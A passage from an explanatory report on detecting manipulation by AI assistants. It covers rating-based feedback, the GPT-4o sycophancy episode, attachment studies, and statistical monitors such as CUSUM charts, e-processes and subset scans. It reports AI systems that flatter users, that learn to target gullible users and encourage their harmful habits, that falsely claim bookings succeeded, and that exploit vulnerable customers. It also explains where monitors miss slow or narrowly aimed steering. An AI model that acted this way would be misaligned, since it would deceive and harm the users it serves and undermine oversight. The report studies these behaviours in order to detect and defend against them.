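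The experiments also provide few norms for judging reliance in a workplace. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly recruited online, and little research has examined how reliance develops over time. A firm that finds a gap of 25 points can compare it with its own earlier figures, but not with a known normal range.

### Why satisfaction is a poor alarm

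People can like advice that harms them, particularly if they don't recognise the harm, so asking users whether they are happy with the advice can miss the harm, though it would be much easier. In the ratings Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with potential distortion. This was true for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions, and it held across subjects.

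Approval was substantially below average when users regretted what had happened and showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. It was above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still thought the belief was true. Low ratings may therefore help an investigator find harm that users have noticed, but successful deception would tend to get good ratings.

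The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They might have liked Claude's warmth just as much without the distortion. Still, training a model on such ratings could reward the distortion. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to train an assistant. They used 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest made little difference to how many were disempowering.

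OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

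In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes to better incorporate memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

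Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model looked good. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

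Approval ratings were used to help train the model and were also among the measures in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well whether or not its advice was good. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and block a launch over behavioural concerns even when the A/B results look good.

User feedback had some value, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend when it recognised the problem. But this behaviour was easy to notice, whereas a purchasing assistant that gave Supplier A nine extra orders a year would provoke few complaints. If it were also pleasant to deal with, its ratings might rise.

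### Attachment and dependence over a month

People may also come to rely on an assistant because they grow attached to it, which can take weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). According to a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants received $100 and gave explicit consent for the researchers to analyse their individual data. Their consent avoids much of the privacy problem that makes ordinary users hard to follow.

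Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, covering distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The average was only 1.45 after the first week. At the end of the month, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were more dependent and lonelier, used it more compulsively and socialised less, even when the analysis adjusted for their starting levels. Dependence had the largest coefficient (0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness).

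Those results don't show that long conversations cause dependence. Participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Someone becoming dependent for another reason would probably talk longer. The link with loneliness also isn't consistent across studies. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use helped to explain it.

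Random assignment provides stronger evidence about the effect of chatbot type, but the results are still hard to interpret. For a given amount of daily use, people with either voice were less dependent than people who typed. But those with the engaging voice talked for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time may hide part of the voice's effect. The advantages of voice also faded with heavy use. Because every participant had a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether using one at all makes people more or less lonely.

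As daily use increased, dependence rose more steeply among people assigned impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, than among those who chose their own topics. People may therefore become dependent on an assistant at work even if it never discusses their feelings.

In her talk, Gausen describes a larger trial of 3,500 people, also lasting a month, at the UK's AI Security Institute. A team led by Hannah Kirk varied the participants' exposure to an AI system and how strongly the system sought a relationship with them. The team controlled this relationship-seeking with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal calculations that strengthen or weaken a particular trait. Because the researchers set the model's behaviour directly, they could test whether it caused changes in the participants.

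Over the month, people sought the AI's company more but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. People became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking models, so a company that checked only its most relationship-seeking models could overlook these. Gausen gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much they would matter in ordinary use.

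If people can want an assistant more while liking it less, rising use is no better than high approval as evidence that the assistant serves them well. A company that tracked both could at least notice when they diverged. The two trials mainly measured feelings and habits, so they don't show whether attached users also accept more bad advice. Researchers could test this by giving participants the same number of deliberately wrong recommendations in the first and last weeks and comparing how many they accepted.

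## Detecting slow change as it happens

A company monitoring its own assistant doesn't know when a bias might begin or how quickly it might grow, so it can't choose in advance which weeks to compare, as researchers running a month-long trial can. If it repeats an ordinary significance test every day, the test will eventually flag an assistant that never changed. Statistical methods designed for repeated checking limit these false alarms, however often the company checks. For slow change, the harder problem is finding something stable to compare the assistant with.

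### Why daily testing fails

Suppose the company tests each day's sessions for an excess of sponsored recommendations and accepts the usual 1% risk of a false accusation on each test. An impartial assistant's chance of passing every day for a year is then 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3%.

The company could instead pool all the sessions since monitoring began and test the total each day. These tests share data, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it keeps growing for as long as the testing continues. The 1% risk applies only to a single test at a time chosen in advance. If the company tests every day, chance variation will eventually push the total past any fixed number of standard errors.

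Dividing the 1% among 365 daily tests would keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 1%. But each day's excess would then have to reach about 4.0 standard errors instead of 2.3, and each test would still use only one day's data. Bourazas explains in *CUSUM charts for detecting persistent shifts* that charts that test each observation separately work well for large, abrupt changes but ignore useful information from the recent past.

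### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines evidence from successive observations in a running score. The score rises when an observation fits the suspected change better than the baseline, and falls when it fits the baseline better. It never goes below zero, and the chart signals an alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit.

With *b* for the baseline rate of sponsored recommendations and *s* for the rate under steering, a common version updates the score *C* after each session:

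new *C* = the larger of 0 and (old *C* + *w*)

where *w* = ln(*s*/*b*) if the assistant recommended a sponsored product, and *w* = ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*)) if it didn't.

To detect a rise from 20% to 22%, the company adds 0.095 to the score for each sponsored recommendation and subtracts 0.025 for any other recommendation. The score then falls by an average of 0.0012 per session if the assistant is impartial, and rises by about the same amount if the rate is 22%.

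Resetting the score at zero stops earlier good behaviour from hiding a later bias. Without the reset, 50,000 impartial sessions would lower the score to about −60. If the assistant then began recommending sponsored products 22% of the time, the score would take almost 49,000 sessions to climb back to zero.

With the alarm limit set at 6.9, the chart would take about 4,900 sessions on average to detect a rise to 22%. False alarms would be roughly 850,000 sessions apart on average, or 16 years at 1,000 sessions a week. They would still happen eventually, so the company chooses the limit based on how long it wants to go between them.

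### Betting against "no steering"

An e-process offers a stronger guarantee. It is a running bet against a hypothesis, in this case that the assistant isn't steering anyone, and its value rarely grows large if the hypothesis is true.

A hypothetical bettor starts with €1 and suspects that the rate of sponsored recommendations has risen from 20% to 21%. Each sponsored recommendation multiplies the bettor's money by 0.21/0.20 = 1.05, and any other recommendation multiplies it by 0.79/0.80 = 0.9875. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of that result with steering divided by its probability without steering. If the true rate is 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.05 + 0.8 × 0.9875 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to make money. If the true rate is 21%, the money tends to grow.

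Ville's inequality limits how lucky the bettor can be. If *E* is the value of a fair bet that starts at 1 and can never become negative, then for any *c* greater than 1

probability that *E* ever reaches *c* ≤ 1/*c*

Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching €1,000, and the chance of getting there is *q*. The bettor then ends up with at least €1,000*q* on average. Choosing when to stop can't make a fair game profitable, so this average can't exceed the initial €1, and *q* can't exceed 1 in 1,000. The company can therefore check after every session indefinitely, with at most a 0.1% chance of ever making a false accusation.

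The average time to reach €1,000 depends on how fast the logarithm of the bettor's money grows. When the bet assumes the true rate *s*, the average growth per session is

*s* ln(*s*/*b*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*))

Dividing ln(1,000), which is 6.91, by this growth gives the approximate number of sessions:

| Actual rate of sponsored recommendations | Average growth per session | Average sessions to reach €1,000 |
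|---|---|---|
| 40.7% | 0.112 | 62 |
| 22% | 0.00122 | 5,700 |
| 21% | 0.00031 | 22,000 |

These averages are close to the fixed sample sizes calculated earlier (57, 5,340 and 21,100), although the risk of a false accusation is only a tenth as large. But the waiting time varies. At a rate of 21%, about one run in ten would need more than 38,000 sessions.

A bettor who misjudges the size of the bias also does badly. If the bettor bets on 22% and the true rate is 21%, the money hardly grows, and reaching €1,000 would take almost half a million sessions on average. A simple precaution is to divide the first euro among several bets. If it is split equally among three bets on different rates, the bet on 21% starts with a third of a euro. It would have to triple once more to reach €1,000 on its own, which takes about 3,600 extra sessions.

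A bettor who starts long before a change will have lost almost everything by the time it comes, because the logarithm of the bettor's money is the CUSUM score without the reset. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard solution: open a new €1 bet at every observation and track either their total or the most successful one. The guarantee is then weaker. An alarm set at €1,000 ensures only that false alarms are at least 1,000 sessions apart on average. For a company with 1,000 sessions a week, that could mean one false alarm a week, and guaranteeing an average of ten years between them would require an alarm set at about €520,000.

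Ville's inequality also requires every bet to be fair given everything that has happened so far. Repeat customers such as the thriller reader break that condition if the list of sponsored books stays fixed. Choosing the sponsored books at random for each session would make the bet fair again, even with the same customers. A mistaken baseline can take the bettor to €1,000 as easily as steering can, and the inequality doesn't protect against that.

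### A bias that grows every week

In the examples so far, the bias appeared all at once. Suppose instead that a service with 1,000 sessions a week starts at a fair rate of 20%, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each week, reaching 22% by week 20.

Comparing each week with the one before will not reliably reveal a rise of 0.1 points a week, because the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points. Comparing each week with the average of the previous eight hardly helps, because that average rises too. The expected difference stays at 0.45 points, about a third of its standard error.

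A fixed baseline of 20% gives much better results, especially if the company adds up all the sessions since the start:

| Week | Bias that week | That week alone, compared with 20% | All weeks so far, compared with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 points | 0.4 standard errors | 0.5 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.0 points | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 1.5 points | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 points | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 3.0 points | 2.4 | 6.7 |

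By week 20, the assistant has made about 210 more sponsored recommendations than expected in 20,000 sessions, and the standard deviation of that total is 57. Even if the company divides its 1% risk among 52 weekly tests, which raises the threshold to 3.55 standard deviations, it has roughly an even chance of detecting the bias by then. The CUSUM chart designed for a rise to 22% would typically signal at about the same time.

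Because of the delay, those 210 recommendations reached customers before anyone could have been confident that something was wrong. A bias that grew half as fast would take even longer to detect. But the total eventually reveals any bias that persists, whereas a comparison with recent weeks may never reveal it.

### What a fixed baseline costs

A fixed baseline doesn't account for good reasons the right rate can change. If new sponsors join and the sponsored share of the catalogue rises from 20% to 22% over twenty weeks, an impartial assistant will produce the same figures as the biased one. Customers may also start asking for different products. Xie lists other things that can change after a language model goes into use, including the documents it searches, its tools, and the model itself.

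Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that this creates an unavoidable trade-off. They simulated small groups of AI agents that learned by questioning one another, while the right answers to some of the questions changed. A chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly flagged the agents' ordinary learning. A chart that compared each round with the previous 200 avoided those false alarms and detected an agent that shifted to giving bad answers over ten rounds. When the shift took 800 rounds, the chart mostly missed it, and the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level.

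Helm and colleagues prove that a chart with a rolling baseline can no longer detect a change once the whole comparison period falls after it. The weakness comes from the baseline, so a CUSUM that measures deviations from recent behaviour has it too. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can accept all legitimate change and still catch every slow adversary.

A company can reduce the trade-off by updating its baseline from information the assistant doesn't control. If sponsorship is unrelated to quality and 22% of products in the catalogue are now sponsored, the fair rate of sponsored recommendations is 22%, whatever the assistant has been recommending. This accounts for new sponsors without building the assistant's growing bias into the baseline. The method is harder to use when sponsors tend to have better products, or when the company can't measure what changed.

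### An unchanged system for comparison

With a concurrent control, the company doesn't have to list every legitimate change. It keeps an old version of the assistant unchanged, gives it the same requests and current catalogue as the live version, and compares the two versions' recommendations. New sponsors and seasonal demand should affect both versions, so they shouldn't widen the gap between them much, but a bias introduced by an update to the live version should widen it.

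Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, made this comparison through a series of bets. The original model and the current one answer the same prompts, and a program scores both sets of answers on a property such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier answers, then bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm. The investigator can also specify how much change is acceptable, and the test then deducts a small amount from every bet so that only larger differences produce winnings.

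Researchers tested the method on three language models by removing their safety training in stages and saving ten altered versions of each. With a 5% limit on false alarms and up to 2,000 answers, the test caught even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, often with only hundreds of prompts. When the model hadn't changed, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. But removing safety training is a drastic change, and a one-point commercial bias would take far more prompts to find.

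Comparing an assistant with a saved earlier copy doesn't reveal a bias the copy already had. Legitimate improvements can also make their recommendations differ, because a better model may have good reasons to choose different suppliers.

The control can also miss influence that has already worked. Suppose the assistant praises Supplier A all spring, and by summer the purchasing manager asks for Supplier A by name. The old version will recommend Supplier A too, because it is answering a question that now names that supplier. To catch this, a company could randomly assign some users to the old version for several months and compare both their requests and the recommendations they receive with everyone else's.

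An outside auditor usually can't save a copy of a commercial assistant, but could instead compare the assistant with an open-weight model on the auditor's own computer. The two would disagree from the beginning, so the auditor would have to watch for changes in how much they disagree.

### When the judge changes

Many monitors depend on a language-model judge, which can also change if its provider replaces the underlying model or someone rewrites its instructions. If the share of conversations flagged as manipulative then rises, the company won't know whether the assistant became more manipulative or the judge became stricter.

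*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes using a set of anchor cases to tell a change in the judge from a change in the assistant. Humans score a few hundred items before monitoring starts, and those items and scores never change. The current judge scores an anchor at regular intervals, and an e-process tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. The assistant can't affect that gap, so if the gap changes, the judge must have changed. A second e-process tracks the scores the judge gives the assistant.

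Li tested this on two public collections of text with human ratings, one of chatbot replies and one of summaries, and arranged each into 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items. In some streams, Li changed the judge after item 300, either by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more generous, or by telling the same model to score more strictly. Li compared the method with two others. The first was a rolling test, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry. After every new score, it compared recent anchor scores with the original ones at the 5% level. The second was a method related to the CUSUM chart, with its alarm calibrated on separate streams in which nothing changed.

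| Method | False alarms when nothing changed (replies / summaries) | Detected the more generous judge | Detected the stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Calibrated CUSUM-type chart | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

The rolling test looks sensitive mainly because it raises alarms so readily. On the chatbot replies, it raised a false alarm before the judge had changed in 16 of the 60 streams. The CUSUM-type chart's poor result for the more generous judge is less conclusive, because Li configured both the new method and the methods it was compared with, and a chart designed for a smaller change might have done better.

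Detecting that the judge changed is easier than working out whether the judge or the assistant caused an alarm. A stricter judge also lowers the assistant's scores, so both alarms may sound. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the other alarm. With a margin of 300 items, it did so in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot replies with a stricter judge, and in all 120 streams of summaries. But in half of those streams the assistant had also become worse. The rule is meant to report only the judge in such cases, since a changed judge makes the evidence against the assistant unreliable. An assistant that began steering in the week of a judge update could therefore go unreported until someone recalibrated the judge.

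The system also needs enough anchors. In another test, Li reduced them from 200 to 50 and had the judge score one after every 20 items instead of every 5. The system then wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 streams of replies where only the judge had changed. A monitor for rare manipulation would probably need many more than 200 anchors. If the judge's false-positive rate rose by one percentage point, it would flag only about two more of 200 harmless anchors, but that error can badly distort an estimate of how common manipulation is.

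Anchors can go out of date as well. If people's idea of acceptable persuasion changes, an unchanged judge will keep matching labels that no longer reflect it. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

### Learning what to look for

For all these monitors, someone must choose in advance what to measure, such as the rate of sponsored recommendations or a judge's score. A narrow measure detects the expected change quickly but may miss any other, while a broad one covers more kinds of change but is less sensitive to each. Zhou and colleagues try to avoid this choice by having the monitor learn what has changed while it runs.

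The monitor first estimates when a change might have occurred. It then trains a classifier to distinguish texts from before and after that point, and bets that the next text will resemble the later ones. To settle the bet, it compares the classifier's score for the new text with the average score on a set of texts collected before monitoring began. The monitor can revise its estimate and classifier any number of times because it always fixes both before seeing the text that will test them.

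In one version, GPT-4.1 mini finds patterns in the texts and turns them into yes-or-no questions. Zhou and colleagues tested it on restaurant reviews in which the share that mentioned ambience jumped from 52% to 88%. The monitor quickly generated a question about ambience and detected the change sooner than the fixed monitors did. One of the fixed monitors had been given a description of the right topic, but the description didn't closely match how real reviews discuss ambience.

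They also tested the method on notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, after the scribe's maker updated its model in February 2026. Each case combined the AI's draft with the doctor's corrections. The learning monitors again detected the change faster than the fixed ones, although a version without written questions was quicker this time. The questions helped the hospital's staff see that doctors were deleting less unnecessary material. That alone could have meant that the drafts had improved or that the doctors had stopped checking them carefully. Many doctors reported that the drafts were better.

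A purchasing firm could use such a monitor to discover that its assistant had begun attaching warnings to every bid except Supplier A's, even if nobody had thought to count warnings. The monitor could just as easily pick up a harmless change, such as people ordering more road salt in winter. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model answering the yes-or-no questions must stay the same, so this monitor needs protection from judge drift too.

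It is also unlikely to detect a very small bias at the settings they used. They compared new texts with only 30 earlier ones, which was enough to control false alarms in their experiments, where the changes were large and the streams short. If 20% of ordinary recommendations are for sponsored products, an estimate of that rate from 30 recommendations has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A company looking for a rise of one percentage point would need thousands of sessions from before the bias began.

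## Manipulation aimed at few people or few decisions

A monitor that pools thousands of sessions can miss an assistant that strongly steers only a few people. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends sponsored products 60% of the time to 2% of its users, and at the impartial rate of 20% to everyone else. The overall rate is 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 60% = 20.8%. At the error rates used earlier, an investigator would need about 32,900 sessions to distinguish that from 20%, and an error of one percentage point in the baseline would be larger than the 0.8-point difference. This is a serious objection to relying on averages, because the people who are easiest to influence may also have the most to lose.

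### Models that learned whom to target

Training can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users simulated by another language model, which rated the answers from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

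In the main experiment, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or smoking. Only 2% of them were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, which implied that the gameable ones were gullible or dependent on it and that the others made their own decisions. To earn the most reward, it had to tell the two groups apart. After training, it encouraged the harmful habits of the gameable users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

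The model could learn to target gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up where half of the users were gameable, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. When the researchers gave both groups identical opening messages, the model had to work out who was gameable from the conversation. It did this imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

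Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, as the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, which made up three quarters of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. But in a ticket-booking task where the booking tool always failed, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, and the assistant learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

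### An early result, partly repeated

The experiment shows that targeting can emerge, but not how often it does. No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are now old too.

The closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found that the effect of model size depended on the task. It trained eleven open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on three of the same tasks. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy task (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more in the general advice and political questions tasks (0.81 and 0.72). The therapist role seemed to make larger models more careful, but they were also better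 at detecting a user's wish for approval from how a message was written. Half of the users were gameable, and none of the models was newer than Llama 3, so the study doesn't show whether a current frontier model would learn to target gameable users if they were only 2% of its users.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is one sign from a real product that user feedback is a risky training signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, provides another. It found that people often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbots' developers concluded that models of user feedback were unsuitable for direct optimisation and used them only as extra scores when ranking answers.

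In inoculation prompting, a later training remedy, developers ask a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better without the request. The method has had mixed results on sycophancy. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports one test in which telling the model to praise users during training made it praise them less afterwards, but the model still agreed with users' wrong answers.

For newer models, the best evidence comes from instructing models instead of training them. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a choice between two options in up to 540 everyday situations. They first asked each model 20 times which option it preferred, and kept the situation if at least 80% of the model's clear answers agreed. They then told the model to promote the other option to customers who either disclosed a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely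 tight for me right now", or stated the opposite.

Given an open instruction to promote the option, 12 of the 15 models exploited a customer's distress or money worries. Jiang and colleagues measured targeting as the rise in such exploitation among vulnerable customers minus the rise among the matched controls. The difference was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money worries across the nine open models, compared with 19.4 and 21.6 for Gemini-3.6-Flash.

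But the pattern had exceptions. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers with money worries less than those without. The results therefore don't replicate the training experiment, but they show that many recent models will treat vulnerable customers differently when a company gives them a reason to. The customers were invented, so how many real customers would have given in is unknown.

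### Searching for the affected group

An investigator who tests the right group needs far less data. In the shopping example, 41 sessions with the affected users would be enough, even after correcting for a search through 1,000 candidate groups. Those users account for 2% of sessions, so the investigator would need about 2,050 sessions overall to get 41 of theirs, a sixteenth of the number needed to test the average.

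Without the correction, an impartial assistant would fail about ten of the 1,000 tests at a 1% risk each. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% among all the tests, as with the daily tests earlier, so each has a 0.001% risk. With 41 sessions, the alarm then sounds at 21 sponsored recommendations. An impartial assistant would reach 21 less than once in 100,000 times, while an assistant that steers the group 60% of the time would reach it nine times in ten. (The normal approximation used earlier gives about 35 sessions, but an exact calculation shows that 35 would detect the steering only 81% of the time.)

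The number of sessions needed grows slowly with the number of groups searched. Ten yes-or-no attributes, each set to "yes", "no" or "either", define 59,049 overlapping groups. Correcting for all of them raises the number needed only from about 35 to about 45, because the probability of an extreme result falls very quickly as the threshold rises.

Subset scanning automates the search. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) lists earlier uses in spotting disease outbreaks, biased classifiers and patients who respond differently to a treatment. The scan assumes that an impartial assistant gives each session its expected odds of a sponsored recommendation, and looks for a group in which something has multiplied those odds by a constant. A rise from 20% to 60% multiplies them by six, from 0.25 to 1.5. If a group has *n* sessions, *k* of them with a sponsored recommendation, and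 the expected rate is *b* throughout, its score is

score = *k* ln(*r*/*b*) + (*n* − *k*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*))

where *r* = *k*/*n* is the observed rate. The scan ignores groups where *r* is below *b*. At a baseline of 20%, a group with 25 sponsored recommendations in 41 sessions scores 16.4, while one with 230 in 1,000 scores only 2.7.

When there are too many groups to check individually, the program changes one attribute at a time to raise the score, then restarts from other random points so that it is less likely to stop at a mediocre group. The best of so many scores will look high even if the assistant is impartial. To account for this, *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) simulates data without bias, and *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) uses a permutation test. The investigator repeats the whole search on each simulated or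 permuted dataset and checks how often its best score reaches the real one. This accounts for the overlap between groups, which makes the Bonferroni correction too strict.

The expected rate should also reflect what each group asks for. If students ask for cheap phones more often and sponsors make most of those phones, even an impartial assistant may give students more sponsored recommendations. Because the scan selects the most extreme group, it tends to exaggerate the effect, so the investigator should measure that group again in new sessions.

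### When no recorded attribute fits

A scan can find only groups that the records describe. If the records had included users' favourite colours, a scan could have caught the model that targeted people who liked red, even though few investigators would have thought to check for that. A scan would have had much more trouble catching the model that identified gameable users during the conversation.

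The table shows how the results of the shopping example change when the recorded group fits less well. All the figures allow for 1,000 candidate groups, and the last three rows use the normal approximation.

| Group the investigator can test | Sponsored recommendations in that group | Sessions needed from the group | Sessions needed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the affected 2% of users | 60% | 41 | 2,050 |
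| 10% of users, including everyone affected | 28% | 810 | 8,100 |
| 10% of users, including half of those affected | 24% | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 10% of users, unrelated to the steering | 20.8% | 77,000 | 770,000 |

Checking a recorded group that contains only half of the affected users is hardly better than checking the overall average, and checking an unrelated group is much worse.

Investigators can add attributes by having a language model label what users disclose, but they have to anticipate which attributes matter. When Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise exploitation of three vulnerabilities and tested them on a fourth, the programs ranked an exploitative sales pitch above an ordinary one 73% of the time. Programs trained on all four vulnerabilities, with the same number of examples, did so 84% of the time.

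If the records link each user's sessions, the investigator can also look for unusual individuals without knowing what they have in common. Suppose 1,000 users have ten sessions each, for 10,000 in total. With an impartial assistant, about one user would be recommended sponsored products in seven or more sessions. If the assistant steers 2% of users to sponsored products in 60% of their sessions, about eight or nine users would reach that threshold. An alarm triggered by five such users would detect this steering more than 90% of the time.

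However, this works only if an impartial assistant would give everyone the same rate. If users' tastes vary as much as in the earlier thriller-reader example, about 17 of the 1,000 would reach seven without any steering. The investigator should therefore replay the unusual users' requests without the sponsorship and see whether the recommendations change, unless the shop picks its sponsored products at random for each session.

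### A decision that happens once

The same methods work for important decisions if there are enough of them. A firm can test its largest contracts separately, as it would test a group of users. If each of four suppliers deserved a quarter of those contracts, an impartial assistant would put Supplier A first four times in a row only 0.4% of the time. But the firm must define "largest" before looking at the results, and the test needs more than one contract.

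Suppose a minister is deciding whether to let two supermarket chains merge, and an AI assistant recommends approval. If an impartial adviser would have recommended it half the time, the advice can at most double the odds that someone has steered the assistant. A single recommendation is strong evidence of manipulation only if an impartial adviser would almost never have made it.

**Replaying the case** can show how surprising the advice was. The minister's staff could give the assistant the same request and documents 100 times without the suspected influence, such as a line in its instructions that favours one of the chains. If it never recommended approval, its true approval rate without that influence would be unlikely to exceed about 3%. The original recommendation to approve could then raise the estimated chance of steering from 1% to about 25%, assuming a steered assistant would always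 recommend approval.

A less extreme result is harder to interpret. Suppose the assistant recommends approval in 80% of runs with the favourable line and 60% without it. Detecting that difference would take only about 130 runs of each version. But if the line never turns an approval into a rejection, three quarters of the approvals given with the line would have happened without it. The staff could prove that the line affects the assistant's advice, but the minister would probably still have received the same advice without it.

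The staff must also keep the rest of the request the same. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models often judged a person's behaviour wrong when evaluating it independently, but left that judgement out when they answered the person. If the original request revealed that the minister wanted the merger and the replay asked for a neutral assessment, flattery could explain the difference between the answers. Replays also cannot reveal an influence that nobody thought to remove, so a hundred identical recommendations may only show that the assistant is consistently biased.

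**Independent advisers** can help even if the minister doesn't know what the influence is. They should work from the original documents, because the assistant's summary may already have left out the best argument against the merger. Several language models may not be independent of one another if they learned from similar text. If the correlation between any two advisers' errors is 0.5, five advisers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Honest experts disagree about mergers, so disagreement doesn't prove manipulation, but it gives the minister a reason to look again before signing.

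**A judgement written before the advice arrives** records what the minister thought and why, but the size of any later change is weak evidence of manipulation. In the DISARM experiment by Smith and colleagues, people who saw no warnings shifted by 15.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 25. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a quarter of these people moved away from the chatbot's aim. A 15-point change was about as likely among people who saw warnings as among those who didn't.

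A minister's reasons for an initial judgement are more useful than the size of any later change. If the minister wrote that the merger would raise prices in small towns and later approved it, officials can ask what information resolved that concern and check whether the information was true. This helps only if the minister writes the judgement down before the assistant prepares the briefing, and doing so may make some people cling to their first view.

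**A later review** can use evidence that nobody had at the time of the decision, but one bad outcome is weak evidence that the advice was biased. Suppose 30% of the mergers a minister approves on sound advice turn out badly, compared with 50% of those approved on biased advice. One failed merger then multiplies the odds of bias by only about 1.7. Reviewers also can't observe what would have happened if the minister had refused. They can learn more by checking the assistant's factual claims and what it omitted, provided that someone kept the conversation, the documents and the exact version of the assistant.

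Independent advice and a written judgement deserve priority when a decision is hard to reverse, because they can improve the decision even if nobody establishes whether the assistant was biased. They are too expensive to use for every routine order, such as gloves or printer paper, so an organisation has to decide beforehand which decisions require them, and it shouldn't leave that choice to the assistant.

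## Finding the cause of a suspicious pattern

Statistical tests can show that an assistant's advice leans toward one option, but an accusation of manipulation also requires evidence of what caused the lean. To find the cause, an investigator has to change parts of the system and watch what happens, examine the model itself, or obtain documents and testimony from the people responsible.

### Four steps to an accusation

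Suppose a longer record confirms that the purchasing manager's assistant favours Supplier A. To conclude that someone is manipulating him, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. The recommendations are tilted.
2. The firm's needs don't explain the tilt.
3. Some part of the system produces it.
4. That part serves an aim hidden from the manager.

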